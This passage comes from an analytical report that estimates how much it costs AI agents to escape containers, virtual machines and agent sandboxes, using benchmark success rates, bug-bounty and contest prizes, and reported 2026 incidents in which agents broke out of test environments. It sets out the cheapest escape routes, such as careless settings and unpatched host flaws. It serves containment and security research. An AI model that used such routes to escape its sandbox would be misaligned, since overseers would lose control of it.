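(Marchand and colleagues also give Opus 4.5's overall rate as 49 and 56 per cent in other places. The table uses their full results by scenario.)

The last four models could use 40 times as many tokens, so the table exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. But the largest of the older models already succeeded on every attempt at levels 1 and 2. Those levels consist mostly of bad settings, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such settings easily arise in developer tools and hastily built prototypes.

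Marchand and colleagues tested the newer models within two months of publishing the benchmark. Mythos Preview solved all 18 scenarios at least once, so a stronger model could hardly improve on it except by succeeding more consistently. The published results don't include GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Cyber, the models behind XBOW's Chrome chain and OpenAI's kernel exploits. AISI also keeps a private set of scenarios for its own evaluations.

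Human solving time was a poor predictor of Mythos Preview's success rate. The model succeeded on 87 per cent of attempts at level 5 but only 30 per cent at level 4. Level 4 has just two scenarios and ten attempts, so the 30 per cent is imprecise, but the other six models in the table also did at least as well on level 5 as on level 4. A developer who ranked escape routes by the cost of a security professional's time would have put some in the wrong order.

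A failed attempt does not always show that the container was strong. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the agent had crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit and could no longer issue commands. The same was true of 47 to 65 per cent of failures for the other three newer models. Marchand and colleagues count these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. But an operator who automatically restarts crashed containers without investigating would give the agent another attempt.

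Other failures occur because the model stops trying. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 27 per cent of attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5, and in 92 per cent of its failures it stopped before it had used up its tokens. It often said that the task was impossible or asked for proof of authorisation. A different prompt or further training might change that behaviour even if the container stayed the same.

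### From a success rate to a cost

If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of an escape, counting failures, is

*c* / *p*.

Marchand and colleagues estimate that many of the 2.5-million-token attempts cost around $1 each. GPT-5 succeeded in 41 per cent of its attempts at level 3, so at that price each successful escape would cost about $2.44 on average. By comparison, Allodi recorded an average of $969 for exploits of known flaws in other software.

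The $2.44 average combines scenarios with very different results. GPT-5 succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts across three of the seven level-3 scenarios, at about $1.07 per escape, and never succeeded on the other four. Its expected cost per escape for those four is unknown, and a handful of failures is weak evidence that it's high. By the benchmark's 95 per cent confidence intervals, five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43 per cent, which at $1 an attempt would mean an expected cost of only $2.33.

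The longer attempts cost more, but Marchand and colleagues don't give a typical figure. If tokens cost the same as in the shorter runs, an attempt using 40 times as many would cost about $40. Mythos Preview did worst at level 4, where it succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts, so its expected cost per success there would be $133. Even if its tokens cost ten times as much, that would be $1,330, a small fraction of the prize for the NVIDIA toolkit.

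A larger token budget also isn't always worth paying for. The success rate in the benchmark rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. Suppose a $1 attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a $10 attempt 20 per cent. An escape would then cost $10 on average using the shorter attempts and $50 using the longer ones. In some scenarios, however, a model seemed to need a minimum number of tokens to succeed at all, so repeating shorter attempts would not work.

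The formula also assumes that the agent can try again. If the operator stops the agent after one crash, the agent gets a single attempt, and *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, matters much more than *c*, the cost of an attempt. When an attempt costs $40 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the expected cost of an escape is $133, but a 30 per cent chance of escape on the first attempt is still worrying.

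Knowing which weakness is present can lower the cost of an escape. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 the weakness, its success rate on hard scenarios roughly doubled, which halves the expected cost if each attempt costs the same. GPT-5 improved little except when it had very few tokens. An attacker can get a similar hint from a published patch.

### Planted flaws and real ones

The researchers put a weakness in every container in the benchmark. The results therefore show what an escape costs when a way out exists, but don't directly measure how many real containers have one. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as the likelihood of breaking into a defended production system.

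Let *q* be the share of containers with a weakness that the agent could exploit. Someone who can try many differently configured containers pays an average of *c* / (*qp*) for each escape. If *c* is $1, *p* is 100 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent (an invented figure), an escape costs $100 on average. If a developer's containers all have the same configuration, either every one has the weakness or none does.

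Nobody seems to have measured *q* for the containers that AI developers use, but the benchmark's history is a bad sign. Its builders were security specialists trying to leave exactly one way out of each container. During development, models found four unintended ways out, which the builders had to close. An ordinary developer with less time and expertise has probably left some too.

The comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov shows that an ordinary installation choice can leave known flaws in a container. Their container product came with every recent fix for its runtime if the operator followed the documented instructions. An operator who instead installed the runtime from Ubuntu's software archive would have missed fixes for three flaws from November 2025, because Ubuntu judged those fixes too intrusive. Both installations would have the same name and market price, even though one would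 have three published, unfixed flaws.

They also checked whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits had relied on. With default settings, code in the container could reach 11 of them, compared with five under gVisor. Being able to reach a feature doesn't mean the code can exploit it, but the result is some evidence that more than a tiny share of the kernel exploits written for ordinary user accounts would work from inside this container.

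### The cheapest-route rule

Let *c*ᵢ be the cost of an attempt by route *i* and *p*ᵢ its chance of success. The container's cost to break is then

*K* = min (*c*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

where the minimum is over every route that is actually open.

The table describes a hypothetical container on a machine with graphics processors. Its first two figures come from the toolkit prize and OpenAI's kernel run, and the success rates in the other two rows are invented. For simplicity, the prize counts as the cost of finding a new flaw in the toolkit.

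| Route | How it is costed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| New flaw in the container toolkit | Contest prize | $50,000 |
| New kernel exploit | OpenAI's average | $1,279 |
| Known kernel flaw, because the host missed an update | $1 per attempt, 1 in 10 succeeds | $10 |
| Careless setting | $1 per attempt, 1 in 4 succeeds | $4 |

This container costs $4 to break. A developer who judged its strength by the toolkit prize would overestimate it by a factor of 12,500. Even if NVIDIA improved the toolkit until an exploit cost $500,000, breaking this container would still cost $4.

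Updating the host does not raise the cost of escape while the careless setting remains. Correcting the setting alone raises the cost to $10, and doing both raises it to $1,279, about 320 times the original figure. The operator can make both changes without buying anything, and exploit prices would not reflect either one.

The rule assumes that the attacker knows which route is cheapest. A real agent may waste effort on closed routes first, although the $1 attempts in SandboxEscapeBench already include that kind of search. Cheap checks are worth making even if they seldom work. A $1 check that finds a way out of one container in a thousand costs $1,000 per escape, still less than OpenAI's average cost for a new kernel exploit.

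### Test environments that failed in 2026

AI developers' test environments failed in similar ways in 2026. Besides the escape through a public kernel flaw mentioned earlier, OpenAI reports that agents got out of a test environment in July through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the company's September update together cover four incidents in which a misconfiguration had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet.

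None of these routes had a market price that a developer could have looked up beforehand. Somebody might have paid for the flaws in the package service, but the service doesn't appear in any of the price lists or contest rules above. Anyone could already get an exploit for the public kernel flaw. The open internet connection required no exploit, and it wasn't a failure of the container itself, since limits on network access are a separate barrier.

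OpenAI responded in part by requiring a microVM for every workload in the affected environment. According to Marchand and colleagues, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already recommended a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it. An agent that escapes the container for $4 then still has to escape the virtual machine, unless the operator has also left a cheap way around that.

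## Hypervisors: rewards for escaping a virtual machine

A kernel exploit used inside a virtual machine gives an agent full control of only the guest, unlike one used inside a container. Many agents already have that control because developers let them install software. To reach the host, the agent has to break the software that provides the guest's virtual hardware, which has much less code than Linux.

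For this reason, engineers generally consider a hypervisor stronger than a container. Prices only partly support this view. The top bounties for escaping a virtual machine are $250,000, but at Pwn2Own in 2026 an escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, was worth $50,000, less than the $60,000 for an escape from a Docker container.

### The core, the devices and the microVM

The core of a hypervisor divides the processor and memory among the guests. KVM, one such core, is part of the host's kernel, so a single exploit for it can take over the whole machine. Guests also need emulated devices, such as a disk, a network card and perhaps a display. On KVM machines, these usually come from QEMU, an ordinary program running on the host. An attacker who breaks QEMU controls only that program and may need another exploit to take over the host. At Pwn2Own in 2025, Zero Day Initiative offered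 an extra $50,000 to entrants who followed an escape with a Windows kernel exploit on the host.

A microVM leaves out most of the emulated devices. Firecracker still uses KVM as its core, so it does more to protect the host from flaws in devices than from flaws in KVM. Let *A* be the cost of an exploit for the core, *D* the cost of an exploit for a device, and *H* the cost of taking over the host from there. If these are the only routes, the cost to break the virtual machine is

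*K* = min (*A*, *D* + *H*).

Suppose *A* is $20,000, *D* is $2,000 and *H* is $1,000, all invented figures. An ordinary virtual machine then costs $3,000 to break (*D* + *H*). If a microVM raises *D* to $50,000, the cheapest route is through the core, at $20,000, and strengthening the devices further would not raise that cost. A reward for "a virtual machine escape" does not show which of these costs it reflects.

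### What Google and Microsoft offer

The rewards in Google's KVM contest, kvmCTF, are the closest thing to a price for the core alone. According to Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), participants book time on a machine with a single guest and try to reach the host through a zero-day in KVM. Techzine notes that flaws in QEMU don't count. Microsoft's bounty for its hypervisor, Hyper-V, covers the core and many of the devices when companies use Hyper-V to host servers.

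| What the researcher demonstrates | KVM, as announced in 2023 | KVM, since June 2024 | Hyper-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full escape with a working exploit | $99,999 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Flaw that would allow an escape, without a working exploit | – | – | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Writing anywhere in the host's memory | $34,999 | $100,000 | – |
| Reading anywhere in the host's memory | $24,999 | $50,000 | – |
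| More limited writing | – | $50,000 | – |
| More limited reading | – | $10,000 | – |
| Obtaining sensitive information from the host or another guest | – | – | $5,000 to $25,000 |
| Crashing the host | $14,999 | $20,000 | $5,000 to $15,000 |

The top KVM reward rose from $99,999 to $250,000 before the contest opened, but Google also changed the task. Vumetric's *Exploit writers invited to probe Chrome’s V8 engine, Google Cloud’s KVM* (2023) quotes the original plan, which let researchers use either new flaws or recently published ones. Since the launch, Google has paid only for zero-days. The two prices are therefore for different tasks, and the increase doesn't show that KVM became stronger.

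The two companies also divide the money differently. Microsoft pays up to $200,000 for an excellent report without a working exploit, so the exploit adds only $50,000, or a fifth of the total. Google pays $100,000 to a researcher who can write anywhere in the host's memory, which leaves $150,000 for completing the escape. Microsoft probably pays so much for a report because it mainly wants to fix flaws, and a good report is enough for that. The different splits therefore probably don't mean that Microsoft considers finding and understanding the flaw most of the work, while Google thinks much of the work remains after a researcher can write to the host's memory.

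In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reported that somebody had earned Google's top reward for a flaw called Januscape, which had been in Linux for 16 years. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, says it was the basis for a winning kvmCTF exploit.

If this was the first claim at that level, the reward had gone unclaimed for about two years. During that time, Schechter's method would have implied that a KVM escape cost more than $250,000. But Kim published a second KVM escape in 2026, for machines with Arm chips, which won a Pwnie award. Risky Bulletin's *Pwnie Awards 2026 winners* (2026) quotes Kim's reaction, "Pwnie is probably the award that motivates me the most". Because recognition mattered so much and Kim's hours aren't public, the $250,000 reward is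 only a rough upper bound on the cost of the exploit that won it. The two years without a claim are weak evidence of a lower bound.

### Who tried at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own publishes its prizes and its entries, so outsiders can see which prizes anyone tried to win. The table combines the rules and results for the Berlin contests.

| Target | 2025 prize | 2025 entries | 2025 successes | 2026 prize | 2026 entries | 2026 successes |
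|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle VirtualBox | $40,000 | 4 | 3 | not offered | – | – |
| VMware Workstation | $80,000 | 1 | 1 | not offered | – | – |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 | 2 | 2 | $150,000 | 2 | 1 |
| KVM | not offered | – | – | $50,000 | 0 | – |
| Hyper-V Client | $250,000 | 0 | – | $250,000 | 0 | – |
| Firecracker | $70,000 | 0 | – | $100,000 | 0 | – |

Seven of the nine entries succeeded. Teams arrive with a finished exploit and get three ten-minute attempts, so a failure on stage mostly reflects an unreliable exploit. The success rate doesn't measure how often attacks on hypervisors work, because nobody records the teams that searched for months and found nothing to enter.

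VMware ESXi has the best record of claimed rewards. Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs won $150,000 for the first successful ESXi exploit in the history of the Pwn2Own contest, according to Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*. A day later, another team won $112,500 for an exploit that, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025), used two flaws, one of which had already appeared in another entry. Two teams had a working ESXi exploit in the same week, after years in which nobody had shown one. The organisers still offered $150,000 the next year.

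Thach won again in 2026, this time receiving $200,000, while the other entrant couldn't get an exploit working in time. The additional $50,000 was for also running code in a second virtual machine on the same host. This matters for containment because the boundary also protects other users' machines, but it may take little extra work once the attacker controls the hypervisor. Thach could also draw on knowledge of ESXi from the previous year, which a first-time attacker would have to acquire.

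The unclaimed $250,000 prize for Hyper-V Client is harder to interpret. Hyper-V may well be the hardest target on the list, but a researcher who finds a flaw in code shared with the server version can report it to Microsoft for up to the same amount, with no random draw or ten-minute limit. A private buyer may pay more than either.

The lack of entries for KVM was plainly misleading. Google was offering five times Pwn2Own's prize for an exploit against KVM's core. The contest was also full, and according to Hackread, one rejected group had found flaws in several products, including KVM. News of Google's $250,000 payment came out less than two months after the contest.

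Firecracker's prize rose by 43 per cent between the two contests, although nobody had tried to win it. Amazon Web Services, which develops Firecracker, had become a co-sponsor, and Childs (2026) says in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* that this allowed the organisers to raise the reward. The increase therefore reflects a sponsor's budget. The hosting company Vercel has since offered up to $1 million in a challenge to escape its Firecracker-based sandbox.

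### An agent in an ordinary virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an August 2026 test in which one of the firm's engineers gave GPT-5.6 Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, the task of breaking out of a virtual machine and reading a file on the host. The virtual machine used KVM and QEMU on the engineer's own development computer, and was the kind the engineer would normally have used as a sandbox. Each time the model succeeded, the engineer updated more of the software.

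| State of the machine | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, missing some updates | One published flaw | Host crashed after about an hour |
| All of Debian 12's updates installed | Flaws with public fixes that Debian had not included | Escape |
| QEMU and its networking software rebuilt from the latest source | Three zero-days and one flaw with a public fix | Escape after roughly 12 hours |
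| Firecracker instead of QEMU | Kernel flaws with public fixes | Host crashed, no escape in the time given |

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but only two were completed. In the first attempt, the agent's exploit for Januscape crashed the host instead of giving access to the file. The engineer had no doubt that the agent could have fixed this with more work. The engineer gave the agent little guidance and mainly had to restart the computer when it froze.

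The agent's last exploit combined flaws in KVM with flaws in the software around it. Real attackers can mix the two routes in the formula above, so *K* may be lower than it would be for either route alone.

Trail of Bits gives no cost for the test. XBOW's agents ran up about $40,000 in AI charges over six days for their Chrome chain, and at that rate 12 hours would cost about $3,300. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the model and the number of parallel agents were different. But even $15,000 would be less than a third of Pwn2Own's prize for KVM. Google's $250,000 prize is a less suitable comparison, because its contest excludes QEMU and the agent relied on QEMU.

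Firecracker did better than QEMU, as we would expect from the reasoning about devices. Pwn2Own's 2026 prize was also higher for Firecracker ($100,000) than for QEMU ($50,000), although sponsorship helped set the Firecracker prize. The agent could still crash the host from inside Firecracker. On a shared server, that would interrupt every other user's work, and Google pays $20,000 for a KVM exploit that crashes the host. The engineer thought an escape might have been possible with more time.

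### How settings and delays change what a price covers

The Trail of Bits machine was "a KVM virtual machine" in all of the first three rounds, and so was the target of Google's contest. The name KVM therefore covered an old installation that the agent nearly escaped in an hour, an updated one that took the agent much longer, and a test machine whose top prize may have gone unclaimed for two years.

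Settings account for part of the difference. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* explains that the flaw affects nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. A Januscape exploit is useless against a host where the operator has turned this feature off. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent also found a flaw that it couldn't use because the virtual machine had no display, and an access-control tool on the host blocked another route. A price for a KVM exploit would not reflect any of these settings.

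Delays in fixing flaws can matter even more, and they arise at several points. The maker needs time to write a fix. VMware (2026) released one for Thach's second ESXi flaw on 29 July, 74 days after the contest. Until then, few people knew the details, so an outside attacker would still have had to find or buy the flaw.

Once a fix is public, the distributors who package the software may take longer to pass it on. The Linux kernel's maintainers released the fix for Januscape on 4 July 2026, two days before the flaw became public. When Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) appeared, every current version of Talos Linux was still vulnerable because no release included the fix. Some fixes never reach older distributions because nobody labelled them as security fixes. The agent used such fixes in the second and third rounds of the Trail of Bits test.

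The operator then has to install the update on the host. A developer who rents a virtual machine can't do this, because updating the guest's kernel leaves the host's unchanged. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* told users that the university would patch its own servers as soon as possible, which is probably all most tenants hear from their host's operator.

A simple model shows how quickly delay can make a zero-day price irrelevant. Suppose that flaws allowing an escape become public *n* times a year, at random moments, and that a host receives each fix *d* days later. The chance that the host has at least one public, unfixed flaw at any given time is

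1 − e^(−*nd*/365).

With an invented rate of four such flaws a year, the results are as follows.

| Delay before the host has the fix | Share of the time with a known way out |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 7 days | 7% |
| 30 days | 28% |
| 90 days | 63% |

If an operator takes 90 days to patch, a $250,000 reward indicates the cost of an escape only about a third of the time. The rest of the time, an attacker only has to turn a published flaw into an exploit. In the first Trail of Bits round, that was about an hour's work plus some debugging that was left unfinished. An agent that runs for months can also wait for a new flaw. At four flaws a year, one arrives every three months on average, and the agent has some time to use it unless the fix is immediate.

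Microsoft, like Google, normally pays nothing for a flaw that is already public. Both rewards are therefore prices for escaping a hypervisor whose publicly known flaws have been fixed, but an agent attacks a particular machine, whose operator may not have fixed them.

### Was the machine too easy?

The obvious objection to the Trail of Bits result is that a developer's computer is a poor stand-in for a cloud provider's servers. The test used Debian 12, which was no longer the current version, and the engineer had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. Even in the third round, the host ran Debian's own kernel, which lacked one of the fixes. The agent also ran outside the virtual machine and connected to it, so it kept working when an attempt crashed the guest. It had information about the host that a contained agent might not get. A cloud provider can install fixes sooner,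 remove devices that its customers don't need and investigate crashes.

Some of these points matter less than they seem to. The agent tried to exploit the missing processor protections, but found the method too unreliable and escaped without it. Updating QEMU and its networking software made the agent take longer but did not stop it. Kim's result also shows that a KVM host can fail even when Google has set it up, as it did for the contest. However, the contest machine evidently had the setting that exposes Januscape, and a production server may not.

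A more serious limitation is that the agent worked from outside the virtual machine. An agent whose own virtual machine crashes may lose its work, and the operator will probably notice the crash. The test is good evidence that an ordinary virtual machine won't contain a model like GPT-5.6 Cyber if the model can keep trying. It is weaker evidence about an agent that gets one attempt on a closely watched server, and it provides no figure for a hardened cloud hypervisor.

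A cloud provider could supply that figure by running the same experiment on a spare server that has its production software and settings but no customers. The agent would start inside the guest and know only what a customer could find out. The provider would make many attempts, end each at the first crash, and record the computing cost. It should also run the agent against a copy of the server with a known flaw left unpatched. If the agent can't escape from that copy either, its failures on the real configuration may show only that it was weak or badly set up.

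Unlike rewards, failures in such a test would give a lower bound on the cost of an escape based on a recorded amount of searching. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. When each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost of an escape is then at least *c* ÷ (3/*n*), or a third of the provider's total spending. Twenty failed attempts at $5,000 each would support a lower bound of about $33,000 for that model, that configuration and attempts of that length. The single failed run against Firecracker is too little evidence for a useful bound, because even an agent that usually escapes will sometimes fail.

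The provider would need to spend about $750,000 on failed attempts to support a lower bound of $250,000. OpenAI spent more than that on its October run against the Linux kernel, so a large AI developer or cloud company could afford a test of this size.

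## Vercel's $1 million challenge to escape an agent sandbox

The hosting company Vercel sells Vercel Sandbox, which runs code written by AI agents. In August 2026 it offered money to anyone who could break out of the sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called the challenge a response to the incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had breached containment during tests. Unlike the hypervisor contests, which used test machines that the organisers set up, the challenge put a price on the boundary that Vercel's customers rely on.

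### What the $1 million covered

The challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The $1 million was the total prize pool. Vercel (2026) capped the reward for a single report at $50,000, so the full amount would have been paid out only after at least 20 successful reports.

| Severity | Reward per report |
|---|---|
| Critical | $25,000 to $50,000 |
| High | $10,000 to $25,000 |
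| Medium | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Low | $1,000 to $5,000 |

Each sandbox is a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and a firewall on the host limits what the code can contact. The challenge covered two boundaries, compute and network. Researchers could break the compute boundary by reaching the host, or by reaching or crashing another customer's sandbox. They could break the network boundary by contacting forbidden destinations, sending data out, or obtaining credentials that the firewall keeps away from the code.

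Vercel offered no reward for a container escape that got no further than the microVM's own kernel. It assumes that hostile code already controls both the container and that kernel, and it treats the container as a convenience for developers. A price of zero seems fair for that layer, given the $1 escapes in SandboxEscapeBench.

Vercel set each reward by the harm a researcher could demonstrate, so two flaws that took the same work to find could earn $5,000 and $50,000. It required a live demonstration and refused reports based only on reading code. Open rewards need a filter like this in 2026. *Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026) describes how Google stopped accepting some reports to its open-source bounty around the start of October because of "a significant rise in automated submissions", most of them invalid.

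Vercel's chief technology officer had already tested the sandbox once against an open-weight model with no safeguards. The model mapped the guest's kernel and built its own virtual machine to test ideas, but didn't escape.

### One Critical finding

Vercel's final tally had one Critical finding, according to Paulos Yibelo's *PwnEscape*. Yibelo's team at the security firm pwn.ai had found the underlying flaw within three days. The flaw was in the host's Linux networking code, outside both Firecracker and KVM, although Rauch had announced it as a KVM zero-day. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) distinguishes the team's results on Vercel's service from those in its own laboratory.

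| Result | Where the team showed it |
|---|---|
| Reading small pieces of the host's memory, repeatedly | Vercel's live sandboxes |
| Crashing the host and every sandbox on it | The team's own machines, set up to match Vercel's |
| Taking full control of the host | The team's own machines |

The Hacker News also reports Vercel's statement that no entrant had demonstrated access to customers' data. Even so, the team seems to have received the full $50,000, a figure that Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) takes from another news site. Vercel had described the maximum as the reward for reading or changing another customer's data, and presumably decided that a leak of the host's memory was close enough to qualify.

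The payment is a loose upper bound on the exploit's cost, because pwn.ai had other reasons to do the work. The firm sells security testing, so the publicity was valuable. It had also done research for Google's KVM contest and built its own system for long AI-assisted investigations, with GPT-5.6 Sol as its main model.

The known dates allow a rough estimate of the labour cost. At the $300,000 a year assumed for Chrome, three days of one person's time cost about $3,500, and AI charges at XBOW's daily rate would add $20,000. The full escape took longer. Rauch confirmed the finding on 3 October, 46 days after the challenge opened, and one person working throughout would have cost about $38,000. AI charges or a larger team would have added to that. The true cost could be above or below $50,000.

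Researchers with a flaw in KVM or Firecracker itself had better-paying places to take it. Google's top reward for a KVM escape, which Ars Technica reported Google paying in July, was five times Vercel's maximum, and Pwn2Own had offered $100,000 for Firecracker. PwnEscape probably didn't qualify for Google's reward, because the flaw isn't in KVM. Vercel's challenge was therefore most attractive to people whose flaws were ineligible elsewhere. Nobody earned a Critical reward for breaking KVM or Firecracker itself, but this is only weak evidence that either is expensive to break.

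The challenge may also have missed flaws in the network boundary. Yibelo's team reported one, but on 12 October the security startup AIR published another that let an agent send data past the firewall. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the flaw seemed to be longstanding, and that Vercel had told AIR it needed time to develop a fix. Either nobody reported this flaw during the two weeks of public searching, or somebody did and it was still open almost six weeks after the challenge ended.

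### Twenty firewall bypasses in 48 hours

In December 2025, Vercel had run a very different challenge, paying researchers to find attacks that its firewall missed. The attacks exploited React2Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on many websites, including those using vulnerable versions of Next.js, Vercel's software for building sites. Vercel was using the firewall to recognise and block these attacks while site owners updated. Ubl's post for Vercel, *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025), says that 116 researchers took part and that the company updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours. It gives the reward as $50,000 for each distinct bypass and the total as over $1 million for 20 bypasses.

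Twenty $50,000 payments in quick succession show that the firewall had more than one hole. A single payment would have shown only that somebody could get past it for roughly that sum, whether it had one hole or several hundred. The twenty payments also allow an estimate of the cost per bypass that includes failed searches. If all 116 researchers worked for two full days at the same assumed salary, their time cost about $268,000, or $13,400 per bypass, which is about a quarter of the reward. The estimate would double if they worked four days each.

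At first, each fix helped little. Vercel kept correcting the firewall, so later researchers faced a stronger version, but they still found ways through for less than $50,000. The payments may have stopped because bypasses became scarce, but the total was also close to the $1 million in the challenge's name.

Duplicate reports could help to settle that. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed from the number seen only once, *f*₁, and the number seen exactly twice, *f*₂. A common estimate of the number missed is

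*f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If 12 bypasses were each reported by one researcher and another four by exactly two, the estimate would be 144/8, or 18 bypasses still to find. If four had one reporter and eight had two, it would be 16/16, or one. The estimate tends to be too low when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Still, a payer that published its duplicate reports would help outsiders tell whether few or many flaws remain.

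The React2Shell challenge received about ten claims a day, while the sandbox challenge had one Critical finding in 14 days, a rate 140 times lower. A single finding is a small sample, but even the smallest gap consistent with the 95 per cent confidence intervals is about fifteenfold. Part of the gap may come from a difference in the number of people searching, but most of it probably reflects a real difference in strength, because a filter that has to recognise every variant of an attack is a much weaker barrier than a microVM.

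### How to read a reward that nobody claims

If Vercel's challenge had ended without a Critical finding, observers could have concluded that an escape costs more than $50,000, but only if people who could have done it for less knew about the challenge, had time to finish, trusted Vercel to pay, and had no better offer.

Bayes' rule shows how much these conditions matter. Start with even odds that the sandbox is "cheap", meaning that some people could escape for less than the reward. If it is cheap, suppose that each such person has an 80 per cent chance of hearing about the challenge, a 50 per cent chance of having enough time, a 90 per cent chance of trusting the payer and a 50 per cent chance of having no better offer. Multiplying these gives an 18 per cent chance that any one of them claims the reward. With *n* such people acting independently, the reward goes unclaimed with probability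 0.82ⁿ. If the sandbox is not cheap, it always goes unclaimed. The chance that the sandbox is cheap, given no claim, is therefore

0.82ⁿ / (0.82ⁿ + 1).

Exploit holders' chances of having a better offer may not be independent of each other, though. If Google pays five times as much for the same exploit, everyone who has one will prefer Google. The last column of the table assumes a 50 per cent chance that all of them have a better offer and a 50 per cent chance that none does.

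| People who could escape for less than the reward, if it is cheap | Chance it is cheap after no claim, separate offers | Chance it is cheap after no claim, shared offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 27% | 36% |
| 20 | 2% | 33% |

All the inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. When researchers have unrelated reasons for staying away, an unclaimed reward is convincing evidence of a strong sandbox if the field is large. But if they share a reason, some doubt remains no matter how many researchers there are. In this example, it can't fall below one in three.

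The same reasoning applies to results that nobody demonstrated in Vercel's challenge. Nobody took control of a production host, but Yibelo's team had a method that worked on matching machines, and a careful researcher has a strong reason not to try it on a server running other people's work. The lack of a live takeover therefore barely changes the odds that one was possible.

### Rewards that rise until somebody claims them

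A fixed reward can only show whether the cost of an escape is above or below it. Schechter's design, which raises the reward until someone claims it, could estimate that cost more precisely. After each claim, the operator would fix the flaw, lower the reward and let it rise again, producing a series of prices for the same boundary.

Google's kernel rewards are a rough approximation. Vela (2022) explains that Google raised them to between $31,337 and $50,337 in November 2021 because, to get researchers' attention, it had to "match our rewards to their expectations." Nine submissions arrived in about three months, and Google then raised the maximum to $91,337. But Google made these changes at its own discretion, and the pay researchers expect depends on other buyers as well as on the work.

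The main weakness of a rising reward is that it pays people to wait. Suppose a researcher has a finished exploit, the reward rises by a fraction *g* each week, and *h* is the chance that somebody else claims it in that week. Waiting one more week is worthwhile on average if

(1 − *h*)(1 + *g*) > 1.

This condition leaves out the cost of making the exploit because it is already spent. If the reward rises too fast, the researcher holds the finding back, so the flaw stays open and the eventual price overstates the cost. The operator can avoid this by raising the reward more slowly, but that takes longer.

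| Weekly chance that a rival claims first | Fastest weekly rise that gives no reason to wait | Time to go from $10,000 to $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 11 weeks |
| 10% | 11% | 31 weeks |
| 1% | 1% | about 6 years |

The climb would take more than 50 years if the only danger were a rival finding the same zero-day, which Ablon and Bogart measured at 5.7 per cent a year. A rival with a different flaw can also claim the reward, so the danger is greater. The danger may also be growing, since a third of the flaws in OpenAI's kernel run were already under public discussion. Schechter's mechanism should work better when many people have AI tools that find the same flaws, but those tools also make the result go out of date sooner. Even a 31-week climb may outlast the model whose abilities it was meant to measure.

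### Bug auctions

Ozment treated the rising reward as an auction in which the first seller to accept the current price wins. Auction theory can therefore help determine the starting price, how fast the reward rises and what happens after someone claims it.

It also suggests other formats, such as an auction in which researchers submit sealed offers and the operator buys from whoever asks the least, paying that person the second-lowest amount. If one researcher would sell an escape for as little as $30,000 and another offers one for $70,000, the first would receive $70,000 by asking for either $30,000 or $60,000, but would lose the sale by asking for $80,000. Sellers gain nothing by overstating their minimum price, so their offers should be close to it.

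But those minimums may have little to do with what the exploits cost to make. Once an exploit exists, its owner's minimum is whatever another buyer would pay. A researcher who qualifies for Google's $250,000 won't accept much less from anyone else, even if the exploit took only a week to make. Asking for offers before the work starts would bring bids closer to cost, but then the winner may fail to produce an exploit.

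The format also needs several sellers who don't coordinate their bids. With only one seller, there is no second-lowest offer, and two sellers who know each other can agree to ask for more. Someone with two flaws can sell one and keep the other for the next auction, so the operator gets a price but the boundary can still be breached.

### Exploit derivatives

Rainer Böhme, a computer scientist who studies the economics of security, proposed a market in exploit derivatives, which doesn't require anyone to sell a flaw. An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if somebody breaks a named system by a given date, and a matching contract pays if nobody does.

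Suppose one contract pays $100 if someone breaks the sandbox by 31 December, and another pays $100 if nobody does. Exactly one of them will pay out, so an issuer can sell the pair for $100 without taking any risk. If traders then pay $8 for the first contract, they collectively put the chance of a break at roughly 8 per cent.

This market could collect evidence that a bounty would not. A specialist who searches for a month without finding an escape has nothing to report to Vercel, but could buy the contract that pays if the sandbox holds. The price also moves every day, even when nobody has submitted a claim.

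This approach has serious weaknesses. The price is a probability, and a break may be unlikely because few people care to attempt it. Tying the contract to a reward of known size would help, since traders would then estimate the chance that somebody can and will break the sandbox for that sum. A referee also has to decide what counts as a break, and PwnEscape shows that this requires judgment. It is unclear whether a contract on "an escape from Vercel Sandbox" would have paid out for a leak of host memory on the live service and a takeover in a laboratory.

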